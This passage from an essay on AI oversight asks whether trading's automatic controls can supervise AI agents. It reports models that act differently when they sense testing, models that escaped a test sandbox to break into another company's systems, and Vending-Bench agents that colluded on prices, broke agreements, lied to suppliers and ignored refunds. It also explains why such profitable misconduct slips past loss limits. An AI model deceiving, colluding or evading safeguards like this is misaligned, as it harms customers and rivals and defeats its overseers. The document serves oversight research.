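The best reply to the sceptics is that the features that set trading apart are matters of degree, and designers can give an agent more of them. DeepMind's plan for a controlled market does this on a large scale. A single company can also do it, using permissions and the computing-time budgets that Passi and Singh describe.

An agent that pays a company's invoices might be allowed to pay only suppliers on a list, from one account, up to $5,000 at a time and $50,000 a day, with the bank holding each payment until the next morning. This agent would have a narrow set of actions and a chokepoint. The company could total its payments in dollars and cancel them overnight, and would be answerable for them. Most of the controls in the table would work for this agent with little change.

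Many agents may turn out to be of this sort. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that most financial institutions will choose "bounded autonomy", in which agents combine signals, prepare orders and analyse completed trades but don't start large-scale trading on their own. This forecast covers only one industry, and a cautious one. Trading may not be an especially easy setting. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calls financial markets the sharpest high-stakes setting for agents, yet automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the AI model prevented the crashes in its simulation.

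This solution removes much of what makes general agents useful. The invoice agent can't write to a supplier about a suspicious charge or look for a cheaper supplier. Companies also want agents that browse, write code and handle correspondence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single malicious instruction to such an agent could lead to mass emails, deleted data or misused credentials. But restricting these agents until they resemble trading programs would rule out most of the work people want them to do.

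The sceptics therefore make two claims, one much broader than the other. The first is that trading's model fails everywhere outside trading. The invoice agent is a plausible counterexample, and a few working systems like it would refute the claim. The second is that the model fails for open-ended agents, which choose their own methods and can do harm that can't be quantified. Narrow agents are no evidence against this second claim, so to refute it, supporters would need to show automatic controls working where an agent has wide discretion and its worst mistakes don't show up as a loss, a surge or a breach of a fixed limit.

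A single product can also combine the two kinds of agent. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent an email account so that it can query charges. The payment limits still work, but they don't restrict what the agent writes. The company could let the payments go through without review and have someone check the emails.

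## The case that trading is poorly supervised too

Some writers doubt that trading's controls work even in trading, though supporters and sceptics of the trading model both accept that they do. One group argues that supervisors control individual firms reasonably well but the market as a whole badly. Another expects the good record to end as firms replace programs that follow written rules with AI that learns its own strategy. If either group is right, a company that copied trading's controls perfectly would also copy their weaknesses.

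### Careful firms and unstable markets

Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 10,000 shares of a company near its current price. Each has a safety rule that takes its trading program offline if the price falls 2% within a minute. A pension fund then sells 50,000 shares, half of what the firms could buy, in small orders. If the first 20,000 shares push the price down 2% within a minute, all ten programs go offline, and almost no buyers remain for the other 30,000. The price collapses, even though every order passed its checks and every safety rule worked as intended.

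The sociologists Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch examine this kind of problem in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022), using documents, 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork inside a trading firm. They start from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow expected serious failures in any system whose parts interact in unplanned ways and too quickly for anyone to step in. Min and Borch argue that automated markets are such systems.

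Min and Borch also draw on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Their staff look for small errors and stop work when something seems wrong. Min and Borch recommend these habits to trading firms, but find that under some market conditions they can make the market less stable. Other firms take the place of one careful firm that stops trading, but if many stop at once, there may be nobody left to buy. In the 2010 crash, many firms' programs paused as prices fell.

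Interviews and fieldwork can show how this happens but not how often. Min and Borch still want firms to adopt the careful practices, alongside market-wide measures. Their finding is stronger evidence against the idea that good controls at each firm make the market safe than against trading's oversight system as a whole, which includes circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone at once. Oversight of AI agents is weaker in this respect, because most of the controls on them operate inside a single company.

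### Trading programs that learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) describes a failure that, unlike a crash, may not be visible. In the paper's simulated market, several programs are given an asset's true value, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. When an informed program trades heavily, its orders reveal the asset's value by pushing the price towards it. The informed programs would earn more if they all traded less, but each could gain by trading a little more than the rest.

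The programs begin without a strategy and use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of the estimated profit from each order size in each situation. After every round, it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards that round's result. It experiments a lot at first and less over time. The programs can't message one another, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

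Dou and his co-authors measure collusion by where profits fall between full competition and a perfect cartel:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competing programs would earn $100 and a cartel $120, programs that earn $115 score 0.75. The simulated programs settled above the competitive level in two ways.

One is a threat to retaliate. Every program trades cautiously as long as the price moves as expected. A large price move suggests that somebody has cheated by trading heavily, and the programs respond by trading heavily for a while, which wipes out the gains from cheating. This works only if random trading is light enough for cheating to show in the price.

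The other is a shared learning error, which Dou and his co-authors call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns $10 on average and a small one $8, and a program has estimated both correctly. Then someone else's random trade causes a $40 loss on one large order. If the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, its estimate for large orders drops to $5. It switches to small orders and, because it has mostly stopped experimenting, never corrects the mistake. A lucky gain of $60 would have raised the estimate to $15, but the program would then have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Only errors caused by bad luck last, and they mainly affect large orders, whose results vary more. If every program makes the same error, they all trade cautiously and all earn more.

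The threat is more likely to work when there is little random trading, and the error is more likely when there is a lot, so a noisier market doesn't prevent the problem. In both cases prices reflect the asset's value less accurately, and other traders lose money as a result.

Few of trading's automatic controls would detect this. The programs collude by placing smaller orders, so size limits don't stop them. They make money, so they don't hit loss limits, and they can collude without moving prices sharply enough to trigger a circuit breaker. That leaves surveillance, but an investigator would find no messages between the firms and no instruction to collude in the code.

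The simulations, however, differ greatly from a real exchange. In them, a few programs use the same basic algorithm and face the same stable market for a very large number of rounds. Real firms use different methods, and their competitors change. It is also unclear whether the result extends to language models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

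Investigators can also find collusion in prices without knowing what anyone was thinking. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers were human, and the evidence was in their public quotes. But academics spotted the pattern before the market's supervisors acted on it, so the case is not strong evidence that surveillance works.

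Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, suggests making firms liable for collusive outcomes and requiring them to prove their innocence. This would avoid the need to find intent in a machine, which the legal scholar Yesha Yadav has also raised as a problem for liability in automated trading. But honest firms would risk being held liable whenever their programs happened to behave alike.

### What the testing rules take for granted

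EU law requires firms to try to catch such programs before they reach the market, where they may be hard to detect. Under RTS 6, a firm's testing methods must ensure that a program does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. When the firm first uses the program, it must limit the number of instruments and markets, and the number and size of orders. It must review and validate its programs every year, and its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how they work.

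The US relies more on guidance. In 2015, FINRA advised brokers to test their trading software before use. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, proposed binding testing standards that year but withdrew them in 2020.

These duties suit a program whose developers wrote its rules. If a program buys whenever the price falls 1% below its ten-minute average, a tester can read the rule, list the situations in which it might misfire and simulate them. "Unintended" has a clear meaning because the developers intended something specific. A program that learned its strategy has no such rules to read. The tester can observe what it does in a simulation, but the market may not resemble the simulation.

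Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, discussed such programs in a 2024 speech. He called them deep trading agents. Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a legal blog, picks out two of his concerns: learned models are complex and unpredictable, and unconstrained pursuit of profit could lead to collusion or instability. To illustrate the first, Hall used a well-known experiment in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon. A trading model could have a similar weakness that no reasonable set of tests would happen to reach. Hall still wanted rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would answer for failures, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

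Language models also make trading strategies harder to test. Firms usually test a strategy on past data, but if a model's training text covers how the 2020 market crash ended, good results on news from March 2020 may come from memorization. A firm can test on events after the model's training ended, but that leaves a much shorter history, perhaps with no crash in it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they had cues that someone was watching. Those experiments deliberately created the conditions for this and don't establish how common it is in ordinary use, but a test is less useful if the model can distinguish it from real use. A test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it, as in his example of a model that learns to hold long-dated bonds because interest rates fell throughout its training.

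### Keeping the exchange and changing the program

The removal test examines what happens to a control when one of trading's features disappears. Learned trading programs allow the opposite test, in which the features stay and the program changes. An AI agent that buys shares through a broker still has a measurable objective, few possible orders, a broker and an exchange that its orders must pass through, quick settlement and a liable firm. If the controls work for a conventional program but fail for the agent, those five features are not enough to make the controls work.

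The test is only clean if the agent can do nothing except trade. An agent that also reads websites and sends emails can do more than the program it replaces. An agent restricted to trading may also get around the restriction. Brunnermeier describes an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which models taking a cyber-security test used an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet and break into part of another company's systems. The models were running with weaker safeguards than usual, and their task was hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how a trading agent would normally behave. It does suggest that a firm has to enforce the limits on what its agent can do.

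Brunnermeier wrote his paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026. He presents it as a speculative study of an adverse scenario and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks. The paper's central idea is asymmetric understanding, in which an AI agent can predict how people will respond, but people's best account of the agent is repeatedly wrong. This differs from asymmetric information, in which one side knows a fact that the other doesn't, such as whether a used car has a bad gearbox, but both know what a gearbox is.

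He defines understanding relative to a question. A person's model of something is good enough if no deeper correct explanation would change its answer by more than an acceptable margin. In symbols, a model M qualifies if

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ and every intervention i that the question covers, where a is the answer and ε is the margin. Aspirin meets this standard. Doctors used it for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it.

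The aspirin example suggests that supervisors don't need to know how a trading program works if its effects stay the same. But unlike aspirin, a trading agent might adapt to its users or learn what inspectors look for, and then its past results would be a poor guide to what it will do next.

Brunnermeier thinks circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But traders can exploit a published halt rule. If trading stops once a share falls 5%, an owner who sees it down 4.5% may sell at once for fear of being stuck with it, which pushes the price towards the halt. Human traders already do this, and AI traders could do it more sharply. They could also trigger halts on purpose to shut out rivals, or take positions in advance for the reopening.

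DeepMind's plan for a controlled market of agents would keep its triggers secret for this reason. But Brunnermeier, writing about central banks, argues that AI agents will work out any hidden rule from behaviour, so only genuine randomness within announced limits stays unpredictable. If the same is true of agent marketplaces, they should randomise their triggers within a published range, even though this would cause some unnecessary halts.

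His objection to kill switches applies mainly to switching off AI trading as a whole. Suppose a program has sold options and is buying shares to cover the risk. If someone stops it halfway, the firm is left with half its protection. If someone stops hundreds of such programs, many firms face losses and demands for more collateral at the same time, and the programs that normally take the other side of trades are gone. He calls the kill switch an illusion because the authorities may not dare to use it in a market that depends on these programs. The argument is much weaker against a kill switch for one faulty program at one firm, because other firms can keep trading.

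Brunnermeier proposes dividing the market, with simple, slow orders going to one venue and fast AI-driven orders to another, so that people could still trade if the fast venue had to close. The drawback is that each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers on ordinary days.

### Signing for a trade nobody can explain

The obvious alternative is to bring back per-decision review for large trades. Brunnermeier considers requiring a person to authorise any AI trade above a threshold. With a high threshold, the agent acts unchecked on most trades, possibly including important ones, while with a low threshold people approve everything without thinking.

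Even a well-chosen threshold for human approval doesn't ensure that the approver can judge the decision. An agent might ask a trader to approve the sale of $50 million of bonds and attach a page of reasons. The same model generated those reasons, and they may not describe what produced the decision. The trader can check that the sale is within the firm's limits, but software already does that. If the trader can't judge whether the sale is wise, the approval gives regulators someone to blame but adds little control over the trade.

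This is the paper's strongest point for anyone designing oversight of AI agents, but it depends on the agent's decisions being impossible to explain. Many decisions will be easier to assess. Human authorisation is still useful when the person knows something relevant that the agent doesn't. For example, a trader may not know why an agent chose to sell bonds but may know that the firm needs them as collateral on Friday.

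### What the Bank of England is worried about

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has similar doubts as a supervisor. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that relying on a person to check all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She wants to know both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together.

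Brunnermeier's objection applies to the kill switch she is considering for faulty AI models. As AI agents make up more of the market, a market-wide switch would become more necessary but would also do more damage.

Official concern has grown quickly. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, cited recent incidents as evidence that both individual agents and groups of them are hard to control.

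Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers agents' use limited in the most important financial functions. But the committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended. Min and Borch made much the same point about careful trading firms.

The Bank is trying to replace some of this speculation with experiments. In Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated financial market. The researchers want to learn which aspects of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee about this line of work in the spring, when the Bank was rejecting the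 charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Breeden gave no results from Logos in the speech, and Business Quarter still described it as ongoing in late November. A useful experiment would give every agent the same bad news and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the agents share an underlying model or have the same instructions. If agents built on different models still sold together, requiring firms to use a variety of models would not help much. Brunnermeier warns that findings from such simulations may change with the model version, the prompt or the tools, so any result would need repeating.

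### How far trading firms use AI agents

Very few firms let AI agents trade freely. The Bank and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms in 2026, and 105 completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any deployment | 80% |
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
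| Acting with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Sensitive acts such as executing trades, including plans for the next year | 9% at most |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The sample includes banks and insurers as well as trading firms, and the firms reported on themselves, so the figures are a rough guide to trading desks. Other reports are consistent with these figures. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Human traders told Risk.net that agentic traders were "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

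Large US banks are giving AI agents jobs in their trading and treasury departments, though, according to Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). These jobs do not necessarily involve choosing trades. Reuters reports in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) that some banks have tightened controls on their own agents because they fear the agents might escape their safeguards.

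These firms have decades of experience with programs that trade without a person reviewing each decision, and they have all five features in place. Yet most still want a person to make or approve the decision when the program is a language-model agent, which suggests they think the kind of program matters. They may also have more mundane reasons. Language models are slow by the standards of fast trading, and they may not make enough money to justify the effort.

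### Setting or program?

The sceptics in the previous section attribute trading's record to its setting. The firms' caution suggests another explanation, that conventional programs were themselves easy to oversee. Somebody wrote their rules, others could read and test them, and the programs kept behaving the same way unless somebody changed them.

Sorting the evidence by setting and program helps to compare the two explanations:

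| | On an exchange | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Program with written rules** | Decades of trading without per-decision review, with occasional crashes | Two sellers' pricing rules on Amazon drove the price of a book into the millions of dollars |
| **Learned or language-model agent** | Mostly simulations and small-scale use | Most general AI agents |

The Amazon example suggests that simple, readable programs also need suitable limits. The collusion simulations suggest that an exchange may not be enough if the programs learn. Neither is strong evidence, since one is an anecdote about a book that probably nobody bought and the other is a model. But together they make it plausible that trading needed both simple, readable programs and an exchange with suitable limits.

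This is a problem for people who want to build an exchange for AI agents. DeepMind's controlled market would move general agents from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left, where nobody has much experience. They would reach the top left, where the long record is, only if they also became as predictable as conventional trading programs.

Firms did not always understand their older programs well. Readable code helped people find and fix faults, but it did not reliably prevent them. Knight Capital's engineers could read every line of its code and still released the faulty version. The FCA found weak simulations and some compliance staff who poorly understood their firms' limits.

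### Recovery after failures

Supporters of the trading model can reasonably reply that markets have failed many times and kept working. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within about twelve minutes, for no obvious reason. Knight's disaster nearly destroyed the firm, but other firms kept trading. A hardware fault closed the Tokyo Stock Exchange for all of 1 October 2020, and it reopened the next day. No supervisor promised a market without accidents, and a system that recovers in minutes or days may be good enough.

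The record supports this for sudden failures, although people who sold at the bottom of a crash don't always get their money back. Future recoveries are less certain. Prices recover because somebody decides they have fallen too far and buys. Brunnermeier argues that human traders will be reluctant to buy if they can't tell why AI traders are selling. In past recoveries, people could usually make sense of the fall soon afterwards.

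The ability to recover from crashes also doesn't address collusion, which can cost other traders money without causing a crash or forcing the market to close. If programs that learned to hold back cost other traders one cent a share on a billion shares a day, those traders would lose $10 million a day, or about $2.5 billion over a year of 250 trading days. That is more than five times what Knight lost.

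## One measurable objective

Trading programs that learned to collude would look successful in their firms' accounts. This is a problem for one explanation of why firms stopped reviewing orders, which is that they could track profit and loss instead. On this view, every program has a running score in dollars, and people only need to look at a program when its score drops. Loss limits are the best evidence for this explanation.

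### How a loss limit works

A firm can tell how a program is doing before the program has sold anything. Risk software values each holding at the current market price, which traders call marking to market. For a program that trades shares, the running result is:

result = money from sales − money spent on purchases + (shares held × current price)

Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares at $40 and sells 400 of them at $41, and the price then falls to $39. It has spent $40,000, received $16,400 and still holds 600 shares worth $23,400. It is down $200, even though its only sale made a profit.

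The software compares this result with a loss limit throughout the day. If the limit is $100,000 and the program loses more than that, the software triggers the kill switch. A firm can also limit the drawdown, which is the fall from the best result so far. A program whose profit peaks at $150,000 at noon and falls to $60,000 by two o'clock has a drawdown of $90,000. The loss limit would not stop it, because it is still in profit, but a $75,000 drawdown limit would already have done so.

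Software can compare a trading algorithm's result with its loss limit without human help, because both are amounts of money. Losses on different shares, in different markets and from different causes all add up to one total.

That number depends on prices, though, and a program can move prices. If it holds 100,000 shares and buying another 5,000 raises the price by 10 cents, its original holding gains $10,000 on paper.

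If a bug makes a trading program pay 5 cents too much for every share, a daily loss limit of $100,000 can catch the problem even if nobody foresaw the bug. A program that buys 500 shares at a time wastes $25 on each purchase, and at ten purchases a second it reaches the limit in under seven minutes.

The other program spoofs. To sell 10,000 shares at a higher price, it first places large buy orders that it is set to cancel. Other traders mistake these for real demand, and the price rises by 5 cents. The program then sells its shares for an extra $500 and cancels the fake orders. After 100 rounds, it has made $50,000 at other traders' expense. This illegal profit has moved it further from the alarm, because it would now have to lose $150,000 to reach its limit. A manager who judges programs by profit may well give it more money to trade with.

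### Duties that profit doesn't measure

Even among honest programs, it is mainly those trading a firm's own money that have one measurable objective. A program that carries out a client's order has to balance several aims. EU law requires firms to consider price, cost, speed and the likelihood of completing the order, among other things.

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 100,000 shares. Buying them all within a minute might push the average price up by 8 cents, which would cost the fund $8,000. Spreading the purchases over the day might cut that to $2,000, but the share price could move by 50 cents in the meantime, which would cost or save the fund $50,000. Although these amounts are all in dollars, which plan is better depends on how much risk the fund will accept.

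The broker also earns its commission whether or not it handles the order well. A badly handled order costs the fund money but doesn't affect the broker's own result, so a loss limit on the broker's account won't detect it. Brokers have to measure how well they handle orders separately, for example by comparing the average price paid with the price when the order arrived.

Some legal duties do not depend on results. In August 2026 the Supreme Court of India held that a court can presume insider trading when someone with confidential, price-sensitive information trades on the market (Mittal 2026, *Insider Trading Presumed When Person Having Confidential Information Trades*). Whether the person made or lost money is irrelevant.

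### Jane Street in India

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares. Jane Street had made $4.3 billion in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI called 48.4 billion rupees of this, then worth about $570 million, unlawful gains. Jane Street denies manipulation, and nobody has yet ruled on the accusation.

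The alleged method relied on two linked markets of very different sizes. Bank Nifty, an index, tracks the shares of twelve banks, and traders can buy and sell options on it, which are bets on where the index will end up. On 17 January 2024, the day SEBI examined most closely, the options market was 353 times as large as the market in the shares, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). A firm that moved the share prices could therefore profit in the options market.

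SEBI says that Jane Street spent the morning buying about $510 million of bank shares and futures, which held the index up. Meanwhile it used options to bet on a fall. In the afternoon it sold what it had bought, the index dropped and the options paid out. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. At the exchange rate of July 2025, the results were roughly:

| | Bank shares and futures | Options on the index | Total |
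|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | −$7 million | +$86 million | +$79 million |
| All 15 days | −$24 million | +$461 million | +$437 million |

A tight loss limit on the share trades alone might have stopped them. But a hedge loses money when the position it protects does well, so halting the losing half of every trade would block a lot of legitimate hedging. Jane Street told SEBI that it was managing its overall exposure. A limit on the combined result would not have stopped the trades, because together they made a profit.

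SEBI's investigators did use profit to choose which days to examine, but they looked at the most profitable days rather than the least. They ranked the days by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and narrowed these to 18 for detailed study, including one they had picked out earlier. The order stresses that profits are "certainly not an indication of any illegality" and bases its case on the pattern of trades. The inquiry began with press reports about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret Indian strategy.

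As part of its evidence, SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, Jane Street's share purchases that morning added up to a rise of 1,653 rupees, and everyone else's trades added up to a fall of 1,659 rupees. The share was trading at about 990 rupees, so Jane Street can't have raised its price by 1,653. The total does show that the firm kept buying at or above the latest price. A trader trying to move the index would do that, but so would a trader who just wanted to buy quickly.

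Jane Street's defence is that this was "basic index arbitrage trading", according to an internal email reported by Business Recorder. Arbitrageurs buy whichever of two linked assets is cheap and sell the one that is expensive. Option prices that morning implied an index more than 500 points, or 1.1%, above the level of the shares, according to *More than arb*, an article on Risk.net, so there was a gap to exploit. But in ordinary arbitrage the two sides are about the same size, and SEBI calculates that the bet on a fall was 7.3 times as large as the purchases. A source told Risk.net that Jane Street was running parallel strategies, which could explain the difference. Market professionals disagreed in *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, where market-makers sided with SEBI, bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation, and most people wanted more details.

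SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and lifted the ban once the firm had deposited the disputed sum. By early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling. According to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026), the firm also says that earlier surveillance reports, one from the exchange and one from SEBI's own staff, found no evidence of manipulation. If that is true, specialists with access to the trading records reached different conclusions about much the same trades.

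The current appeal concerns which documents SEBI must hand over. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, and SEBI said it was still investigating, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI will release the money if it finds no manipulation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

SEBI alleges a deliberate scheme, but a program that learns from profit might find a similar one by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) includes manipulation across linked markets among its case studies of such programs.

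### A good score for the wrong reason

A program can also make honest profits for years while pursuing the wrong goal. One example is the model Brunnermeier describes, which learned to hold long-dated bonds.

Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, and the prices of long-dated bonds rise most. A bond fund that gains about 15% for each percentage point that rates fall is an excellent investment to hold through a decades-long decline in rates. A system trained on data from those decades to earn the best return for its risk may instead learn the goal "hold long bonds". Both goals lead to the same trades and the same score throughout the training data, so developers can't tell from the score which one the system learned. AI researchers call it inner misalignment when a system's effective goal differs from the one its developers trained it on.

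Then rates start to rise, and the system competently keeps buying long bonds. With $10 million in the fund, a rise of one percentage point would cost about $1.5 million. A drawdown limit of $500,000 would stop the system after a rise of about a third of a point, so the single measure works here, but only after the fund has lost the money. The measure also doesn't identify the cause. If the firm blames bad luck and restarts the system, the system will buy long bonds again.

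An opinion piece on Advisor Perspectives suggests that regulators should require information about AI trading agents' objectives, testing and limits. Information about testing and limits would be useful, but the stated objective would not have helped in this case, because the firm would have truthfully reported the goal it trained the system on.

### General agents with one score

Brunnermeier points out that many current AI agents don't simply maximise one number when people use them, because instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape what they do. Some tests do give general agents a single score, and their results resemble those of the two programs with the $100,000 limit.

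In Vending-Bench, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. The second version's main score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Models must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

In a test whose results were published in July 2026, three models ran rival simulated vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 without telling that model for a week, lied to suppliers about competing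 offers and ignored complaints that called for refunds.

None of this obviously reduces the balance, and some of it probably increases it. By contrast, the vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* failed in a way that anyone could see in its accounts. As models get better at running a business, a loss limit may catch fewer of their failures, because more of the remaining failures make money.

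The link between misconduct and profit is uncertain, however. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. But at its highest effort setting, the model also reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may explain the lower earnings. The set-up can also encourage ruthlessness. In at least one earlier competitive round, the instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page on the company's tests. And Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in its own tests, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

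Misconduct also varies between models given the same work. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations at the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. All three models in the Vending-Bench round had the same chance to propose a cartel, so a score that rewards collusion doesn't make every model start it, and the choice of model matters. But even an agent that cheated on only 1% of its tasks would cheat ten times a day at a company that ran 1,000 tasks daily. If the cheating worked, the company would count those tasks as completed.

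### Work without a score

Much of the work that companies want to give agents has no equivalent of profit. A lawyer who checks an agent's draft contract asks whether the cited cases exist, whether the terms match what the client wants and whether anything is missing. These answers can't be added into a total, because a correct citation doesn't make up for a missing clause the way a gain on one share makes up for a loss on another.

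Research has the same difficulty, because an acceptable answer can hide a bad method, as it did in the fruit-fly experiment.

The easiest things to count in administrative work may be poor guides to its quality. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 benefit applications in a week and refuses 400. Its speed is easy to measure, but an agent judged on speed could do well by refusing every complicated case. Staff have to read some of the refusals to find out whether they are right. If they reread 50 and find four mistakes, the best estimate is 32 wrong refusals among the 400, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about a dozen to about 75. Staff can correct the four mistakes they found, but the other applicants who were wrongly refused have to appeal.

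Sampling like this takes less work than reviewing every decision, but people still have to judge individual decisions. A loss limit avoids the need for such judgement by relying on a single measurable objective, so removing that objective greatly weakens it.

The office could create a score by charging the agent $500 for each wrong refusal and $5 for each day of delay. But someone would still have to find the wrong refusals, and the agent would have no reason to avoid any harm that nobody had priced. Brunnermeier cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

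Trading firms could therefore rely on profit and loss instead of a reviewer only to notice failures that cost them money. Companies can do the same for any agent that spends money, by capping its losses. Catching profitable wrongdoing still requires investigators who examine how the profit was made, as SEBI's did.

Harm to other people often becomes visible only when they complain. The customers in Vending-Bench complained, but their messages went to the agent that owed them refunds. A company could send such complaints to an employee instead.

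## A narrow set of possible actions

A loss limit acts only after a program has lost money. Pre-trade checks act earlier and don't require measuring how well the program is doing. They need little more than the contents of the order. Firms may also have been able to stop reviewing orders because an order is a short form and software can check every field.

### The order form

A share order has five main fields: the instrument (which share), the side (buy or sell), the size, the price and the order type. The most common types are a market order, which trades at the best available price, and a limit order, which trades only at the stated price or better. A program can do very little with an order. Nasdaq, for example, lets participants enter, replace or cancel one.

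The fields in an order also accept only a limited range of values. According to B2BITS's *Inbound Messages*, a software vendor's guide to Nasdaq's format, an order has one character for the side (such as buy or sell), eight for the share's symbol and a whole number from 1 to 999,999 for the size. This limits a single order for a $40 share to about $40 million, however badly a program malfunctions.

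Real orders can be longer. Cboe's *New Order* lists more than a dozen optional fields, such as the minimum quantity to trade. But most fields take a number or a code from a fixed list. In Cboe's *New Order Single*, which covers futures, the order type must be market, limit or stop limit (a limit order that takes effect only once the price reaches a set level).

Suppose a program tries to buy 12,000 shares at $40.30 each when the latest price is $40. The firm's software runs four checks:

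| Check | Calculation | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12,000 × $40.30 = $483,600 | $1 million | Pass |
| Price band | $40.30 is 0.75% above $40 | 2% | Pass |
| Total exposure | $4.6 million already held or on order + $483,600 = $5,083,600 | $5 million | Fail |
| Message rate | 38 messages this second, including this one | 50 | Pass |

The software rejects the order, although it is less than half the maximum size for a single order. An order for 9,900 shares would have passed. The last two checks use running totals, but all four are simple arithmetic.

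### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A trader can make a very large error even on a short form. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index that stood at about $7,684, and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

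The trader then checked the value on the screen. The system normally calculated it by multiplying the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The screen showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected 58 million and carried on.

The orders then went through several layers of control:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits blocked them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
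| The trading program did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
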